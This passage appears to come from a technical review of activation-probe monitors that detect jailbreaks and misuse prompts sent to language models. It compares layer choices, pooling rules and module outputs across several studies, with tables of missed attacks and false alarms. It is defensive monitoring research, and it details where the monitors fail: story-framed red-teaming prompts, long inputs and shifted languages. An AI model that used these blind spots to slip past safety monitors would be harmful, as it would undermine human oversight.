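If late layers can fail while middle ones still work, a detector might do better with a few well-chosen layers than with all of them. Liu and colleagues train a small neural network on the last token at each layer and measure how similarly these probes respond to different attacks. They discard layers whose responses are redundant and combine the rest with a logistic regression. The resulting detector, Sentinel, has fewer than five million parameters.

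Liu and colleagues report more than 94% accuracy under adversarial attacks, while the moderation systems they used as baselines fell below 70%. That comparison doesn't measure the benefit of extra layers, because the baselines work on the model's output. They also report that Sentinel consistently outperforms single-layer defences. Such an advantage can be attributed to combining layers only if the baseline is the best single probe from the same set of layers, chosen without the test attacks. Selecting layers because they complement each other on known attacks is also risky, since they may all fail on a new one.

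*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reduces the number of inputs within each layer instead. It trains a linear probe on each layer's pooled activations with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the total size of the weights that drives many of them to exactly zero. It keeps the coordinates with the largest remaining weights and combines them across layers, weighting each layer by its performance. This leaves fewer opportunities to overfit than joining every activation. But a coordinate that identifies a dataset can keep a large weight under the penalty as easily as one that identifies harm. Performance on familiar data is also little basis for deciding how much weight each layer should get.

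The earliest layers are the best candidates for removal. Before the first layer, a token's activation is its embedding, a fixed vector for each entry in the model's vocabulary (apart from position information in some models). A linear probe on these embeddings therefore gives each token the same score whatever the surrounding text. The score of a word that never occurred in training depends only on how its embedding aligns with those of the words that did. With the usual penalty on squared weights, a token whose embedding is at right angles to all the training activations contributes nothing, however dangerous the word. The problem is worse at the end-of-turn position, where the embedding is the same for every prompt.

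The first few layers add some context, but Wang and colleagues' first-layer probes did poorly on AdvBench, which suggests that this context isn't enough. A joined probe that includes these layers can use them to fit its training data, and its validation score won't show that they are useless on new words.

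## Jailbreak tests of pooling rules in production-style probes

A probe on a good layer can still miss a jailbreak if its pooling rule gives too little weight to a few suspicious tokens. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the layer fixed and varied the pooling rule. Their probes check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyber misuse, such as requests for help breaking into a computer system. This misuse is hard to detect because legitimate security work uses much of the same vocabulary.

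### How the Gemini test works

Every probe uses a single layer halfway through the model. The training set has 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, and only 41 are multi-turn attacks. For each design, the team trained 100 probes that differed only in their random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

The validation loss is a weighted average of error rates, and the team also used it to set each probe's threshold. A false alarm on an ordinary benign prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real traffic contains few attacks. A false alarm on a benign security prompt counts less than half as much as a missed attack.

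The validation data differ from the test data. The short benign prompts in the validation data are unrelated to coding, while those in the test are all coding requests. The jailbreaks appear only in the test. The benign security conversations appear in training and in the test but not in validation, so flagging them does not lower a probe's validation score.

Three of the test sets matter most for comparing pooling rules under attack:

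- The known jailbreaks are 17,108 prompts, made by applying a list of public rewriting methods to fewer than 1,000 harmful requests. Each request appears about 19 times on average, so these are far from 17,108 independent tests.
- The automated red-teaming set has 431 prompts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked a harmful request into a story. An automatic grader checked that the model's answer was still as harmful as the answer a version without safety training gave to the original request.
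- The benign multi-turn set contains conversations about security that resemble a gradual attack but never become malicious.

### MultiMax and rolling attention pooling

Apart from the linear baselines, the designs here first pass each token's activation through the same small neural network. Call its output y(t). MultiMax then scores the prompt as

s = Σ max over t of [v_h · y(t)]

where the sum runs over several "heads", each with its own learned vector v_h. Every head picks the token that scores highest for it, and different heads can pick different tokens. If one head's highest score is 4 at the name of a target and another's is 3 at a request for working code, the two add 7 to the total.

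Rolling attention pooling computes a weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

r(t) = Σ a(j) · (v·y(j)) / Σ a(j), with j running from t − 9 to t

s = the largest r(t)

The weight a(j) is exp(q·y(j))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(q·y(u)) over every token u in the prompt. Z cancels because it appears in each term of both sums, so text outside the window doesn't affect the window's score.

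In the first section's example with token scores of 6, 6 and 3, ordinary attention gave the harmful prompt 5.88 at 10 tokens but only about 0.05 at 100,000. With the same weights, rolling attention gives about 5.9 at either length. However, it also gives about 5.9 to the benign prompt with one stray token, because nearly all the weight in that token's window goes to it. Restricting attention to a window prevents dilution, but the probe still has to learn which single tokens to ignore.

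A designer can also train a probe with one pooling rule and use it with another. Kramár and colleagues trained some probes with attention pooling and then replaced the weighted averages with maxima, a method they call attention-trained MultiMax. Their moving-average probe is similarly trained with mean pooling, but in use it takes the peak of a moving average.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

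All figures are percentages, and lower is better in every column:

| Probe | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-teaming prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Benign multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 70.48 | 47.56 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Attention | 2.40 | 43.39 | 35.91 | 3.28 |
| Rolling attention | 2.41 | 42.46 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 3.58 | 22.97 | 22.01 | 11.48 |
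| MultiMax, trained with maxima | 5.17 | 44.78 | 30.50 | 3.28 |
| Linear, moving average | 2.95 | 14.15 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
| MultiMax, trained with attention | 0.8 | 3.94 | 2.70 | 70.49 |

The team selected rolling attention for its further experiments. Attention-trained MultiMax misses only 3.94% of the red-teaming prompts, compared with 42.46% for rolling attention, but it also flags 70% of the harmless security conversations. A probe that flagged 70% of all conversations at random would miss only 30% of attacks, so a low miss rate can come from an over-sensitive probe rather than from better generalization.

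The last two columns allow a fairer comparison because the team built both sets as synthetic conversations about security. The moving-average probe flags 95% of the attacks and 75% of the benign conversations, a difference of 19 points. The difference is 27 points for attention-trained MultiMax. Ordinary attention and rolling attention are much better at telling attacks from benign conversations, with differences of about 61 and 62 points.

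Results with a stricter threshold support this explanation. The team repeated the analysis with one-fifth of the weight on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds. Attention-trained MultiMax missed 9.28% of known jailbreaks and 41.53% of red-teaming prompts, and still flagged 24.59% of benign conversations. Ordinary attention, in the table above, misses about as many red-teaming prompts but flags only 3.28% of benign conversations. Most of attention-trained MultiMax's apparent advantage on red-teaming prompts therefore disappears when it flags fewer conversations.

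The over-sensitivity probably comes from switching the pooling rule after training. A maximum is never lower than a weighted average of the same scores, so the switch can only raise a prompt's score. The threshold rises too, but the team set it on short prompts, and longer texts have more chances to contain a high-scoring token. If one benign token in 10,000 scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a 100-token prompt would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time and a 5,000-token conversation 39% of the time. During training with averages, a few high scores in a benign prompt barely increase the loss, so training does little to remove them. Training with maxima penalizes them more, and MultiMax trained this way flags only 3.28% of the benign conversations, but it also misses 44.78% of the red-teaming prompts.

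Rolling attention scored with MultiMax misses 22.97% of red-teaming prompts, roughly half as many as ordinary rolling attention, and flags the same share of benign multi-turn conversations. However, it flags 12.75% of short benign security prompts, compared with 6.71% for ordinary rolling attention.

The false-alarm rates are also imprecise. All are multiples of 1/61, so the benign multi-turn set probably has only 61 conversations. Ordinary attention would then have flagged two of them and rolling attention seven, which is too small a difference to rank the designs. The over-sensitive probes would have flagged 43 and 46, which chance can't explain.

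### Why known jailbreaks were easier to catch than plain attacks

Ordinary attention missed 9.98% of plain, short attacks but only 2.40% of the known jailbreaks made from such attacks. Rolling attention missed 8.58% and 2.41%, respectively. Jailbreak rewriting made harmful requests easier for these probes to detect, probably because the rewriting itself looks suspicious. None of the benign test sets includes harmless requests rewritten in the same ways, so we can't tell how much the probes were detecting harm and how much they were detecting the jailbreak rewriting.

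That difference matters for an unfamiliar attack. The red-teaming prompts are stories and may have fewer of the usual signs of a jailbreak, and both attention designs missed over 40% of them. By contrast, the mean linear probe missed 13.69% of plain attacks and 70.48% of known jailbreaks, as one would expect if the text a jailbreak adds dilutes the average.

The Gemini results for the two linear probes may understate what a well-trained linear probe can do. On a collection of public datasets without a deliberate distribution shift, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a standard logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings that suit larger probes.

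The team also prompted language models to classify the same requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.74% of known jailbreaks and 20.65% of red-teaming prompts, and it flagged 19.67% of the benign multi-turn conversations. It did worse than the attention designs on known jailbreaks and better on the stories. Using rolling attention for most prompts and sending the 8% with uncertain scores to Flash gave a lower estimated error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

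### Test loss, designs and seeds

The study ranks designs by test loss, which combines the error rates on all nine test sets. The published values are consistent with averaging the error rates within each of three types of test set, then weighting those averages 50 for ordinary benign prompts, 5 for attacks and 2 for benign security prompts. Each of the five attack sets then has a weight of 1/57. Rolling attention misses 42.46% of the red-teaming prompts, but under this weighting those misses account for only about 0.7 percentage points of its 2.64% loss. Attention-trained MultiMax has a loss of 21.93%, almost all of it from false alarms on ordinary benign prompts.

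On long inputs, which are a case of dilution, attention pooling misses 87.88% of the attacks and rolling attention misses 3.03%. Without that attack set, attention pooling would have a lower loss than rolling attention, about 2.4% compared with 2.9%.

The team tested whether the ranking could be due to lucky seeds by repeatedly resampling the 100 seeds for each design and comparing the probes that did best on validation in each sample. Rolling attention beat both linear probes every time and ordinary attention in over 99.6% of comparisons. But it beat the same probe scored with MultiMax in only 48%, so the test does not show which of those two is better.

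Rolling attention was also tied, at 51%, with a design found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The final one uses both the highest and the lowest value of each learned feature across the tokens. Compared with rolling attention, it missed fewer red-teaming prompts, at 27.61%, but almost five times as many known jailbreaks, at 11.28%. Designs with the same overall loss can therefore fail on different attacks. The resampling also ignores uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, so the percentages overstate how certain even the clear differences are.

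The choice of design affected test loss far more than the choice of seed. At the median seed, the loss was 0.064 for the mean linear probe and about 0.025 for the best design. Using the seed that did best on validation instead of the median seed lowered the loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across designs.

Seeds mattered more for some designs that use maxima. A 20-head version of rolling attention, scored with MultiMax, had a loss of 0.076 at its median seed, 0.045 at the seed chosen on validation data, and 0.022 at the seed that did best on the test data. Comparing these designs on a single training run each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

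Kramár and colleagues did not test probes that use all layers, and they list this as a limitation. Their results therefore can't show whether the all-layer probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* would do better on the same attacks, or whether rolling attention would still be among the best designs if the probes used more layers.

### Averaging the eight highest windows

He and colleagues combine all layers and try to reduce false alarms by changing how the probe learns from its highest-scoring text. They begin with the 16-token sliding-window mean from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. If z̄(t) is the mean score of the window that ends at token t, the training score of an exchange is

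s = (sum of the K largest values of z̄(t)) / K

with K = 8. For harmless exchanges, the training loss also includes a penalty on uneven window scores:

penalty = λ · Σ p(t) · (z̄(t) − μ)² / Σ p(t), with p(t) = σ(z̄(t)/2)

Here μ is the average of z̄(t) with weights p(t), and λ is 0.01. The weights make high-scoring windows count more, so the penalty mainly discourages sharp peaks. The team leaves the penalty out for harmful exchanges, which can contain several separate harmful passages. Including it for those exchanges usually lowered performance.

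Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so the evidence in all eight windows can come from one passage or even one token. If one token scores 32 and all the others score 0, the sixteen windows containing that token each have a mean of 2. The score is then 2, the same as for a passage of 23 tokens that each score 2.

The benefit must therefore come mainly from the weights that training produces. In use, the team smooths the window scores with an exponential moving average that gives each new score a weight of 0.1, instead of computing the top-eight average.

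The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The biology probes were trained on attacks that split up or disguise harmful content, and were tested on two datasets. The first combined the roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges from *Constitutional Classifiers++* with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. The second contained conversations about biology, some of which violated a safety policy.

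The table gives AUROC on the logarithmic scale that Cunningham and colleagues prefer, where guessing scores about 2%. The two values marked "about" follow from published averages:

| Model | Red-team attacks and ordinary chat: rolling attention | Red-team attacks and ordinary chat: top eight windows | Biology conversations: rolling attention | Biology conversations: top eight windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
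| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.41 | 96.00 | 19.58 | 68.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.19 | 94.07 | about 17.3 | 66.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.22 | 95.24 | about 49.2 | 73.99 |

When the benign data are ordinary conversations, the two designs score within three points of each other, and rolling attention scores higher on Gemma. When the benign conversations are also about biology, rolling attention does far worse. The security conversations in the Gemini study similarly revealed over-sensitive probes. However, the comparison by He and colleagues doesn't directly test the Gemini probe, because it used different models and training data and gave every design activations from all layers.

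Most of the gain over the original sliding-window probe comes from the top-eight rule. On Llama, the average logarithmic-scale score over the two biology tests rose from 65.35 to 78.83 with the rule, and to 82.15 when the penalty was added. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%. The study also reports a 35.55% gain in TPR at 1% FPR. This figure is probably in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain reported on the logarithmic scale is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35.

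The evidence is weaker outside biology. In tests on chemical weapons, the full method scored 81.68 on Llama and the sliding-window probe scored 78.93, but the full method's standard deviation between runs was 2.56. On the high-stakes datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, attention, softmax or mean pooling often did best. Those texts average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the biology and chemistry exchanges, so they contain less harmless text in which a probe could find a misleading peak.

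On the test sets, eight windows did better than four or sixteen, and a moving-average weight of 0.1 did better than higher weights. The main results use the best values from these comparisons, so performance on new data may be somewhat lower.

The method reduces false positives triggered by alarming words but doesn't eliminate them. The team wrote 448 harmless prompts around 64 terms associated with biological weapons, in contexts such as crossword clues and typo corrections. AUROC fell for every probe and for a fine-tuned classifier. The top-eight probe beat the sliding-window probe by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, but ranked second on both models. Most of the probes also flagged players' requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

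Inputs optimised against a particular probe could defeat it more often than the attacks in either study did, and neither team claims that its pooling rule solves this problem.

More selective pooling can also hurt performance on other data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, learned attention pooling did worse than mean pooling with the anchor-based method, especially on long answers, although the two performed similarly in ordinary probing on a single model. Balancing the classes in training helped considerably. The team suggests that when one class is rare, the probe has too few examples to learn which tokens to weight.

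*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of activation probes and separate guard models, found that using the last token worked best, with a mean AUROC of 0.952 across 20 domains, compared with 0.885 for maximum pooling and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. No text was longer than 512 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about long conversations.

### Residual stream, MLP output or attention output

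A probe can read a layer's attention output or MLP output as well as the residual stream. According to *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), probing a module's output tests what that module contributes, while comparing the residual stream before and after the module tests how that contribution changes the information available to later layers.

He and colleagues report that probes on MLP and attention activations beat probes on the residual stream by 7% to 12% on the logarithmic AUROC scale. That range comes from the chemistry tests. For the top-eight design, these are the gains over the residual stream in points:

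| Model | Chemistry: MLP output | Biology: best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 1.5 (attention output) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 3.6 (MLP output) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 2.4 (attention output) |

The best choice therefore depends on both the subject and the model. In the biology tests on Llama, attention output was 1.5 points better than the residual stream and 3.5 points better than MLP output, so MLP output was about two points worse than the residual stream. The team chose attention output for biology and MLP output for chemistry after comparing their performance. A designer without labelled attacks from the new domain could not make that choice reliably.

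The large gain in chemistry is somewhat surprising because these probes join all layers, and the previous section showed that a joined probe can already recover what each layer added. But the probe recovers only the sum of the attention and MLP outputs, so it can't weight them differently. Separate MLP activations could help if the attention output adds noise. They could also be easier to train on, because the probe doesn't have to find small differences between large, similar vectors. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

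Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) made the first section's comparison on Llama-3.1-8B in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. Mean accuracy under distribution shift was 0.65 for attention output and 0.60 for the residual stream. At each layer, they trained 55 linear probes, one for each type of harm, using only ten harmful and ten benign prompts per probe. The final score is the highest of the 55 probes' scores.

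The test under distribution shift used 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 maths problems, so a five-point difference is ten prompts. Maths problems are also so unlike harmful requests that they are a poor test of false alarms. Probes on attention output caught many HarmBench prompts at intermediate layers but far fewer near either end of the model. With the residual stream, detection was generally low and peaked at a somewhat earlier layer. The probes also caught far fewer HarmBench prompts on Qwen2-7B.

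In the compliance audit, this choice had almost no effect. Attention output raised mean AUROC from 0.952 to 0.956, with gains in 15 of 20 domains, none statistically significant. MLP output made little difference. The audit's probe used the difference between class averages at the last token, while He and colleagues trained on thousands of examples with all layers, so the advantage of module outputs may depend on the training method as well as on the subject.

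Signals from attention can also fail badly under shift. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) trained classifiers on the responses of attention heads, the separate units inside each attention module, rather than on the attention output that the other studies use. Three kinds of classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on familiar data. On Japanese prompts, linear probes scored between 0.01 and 0.08, and a classifier built from decision trees scored 0.228. Scores that far below 0.5 mean that the classifiers still separated the two classes but ranked them in the wrong order.
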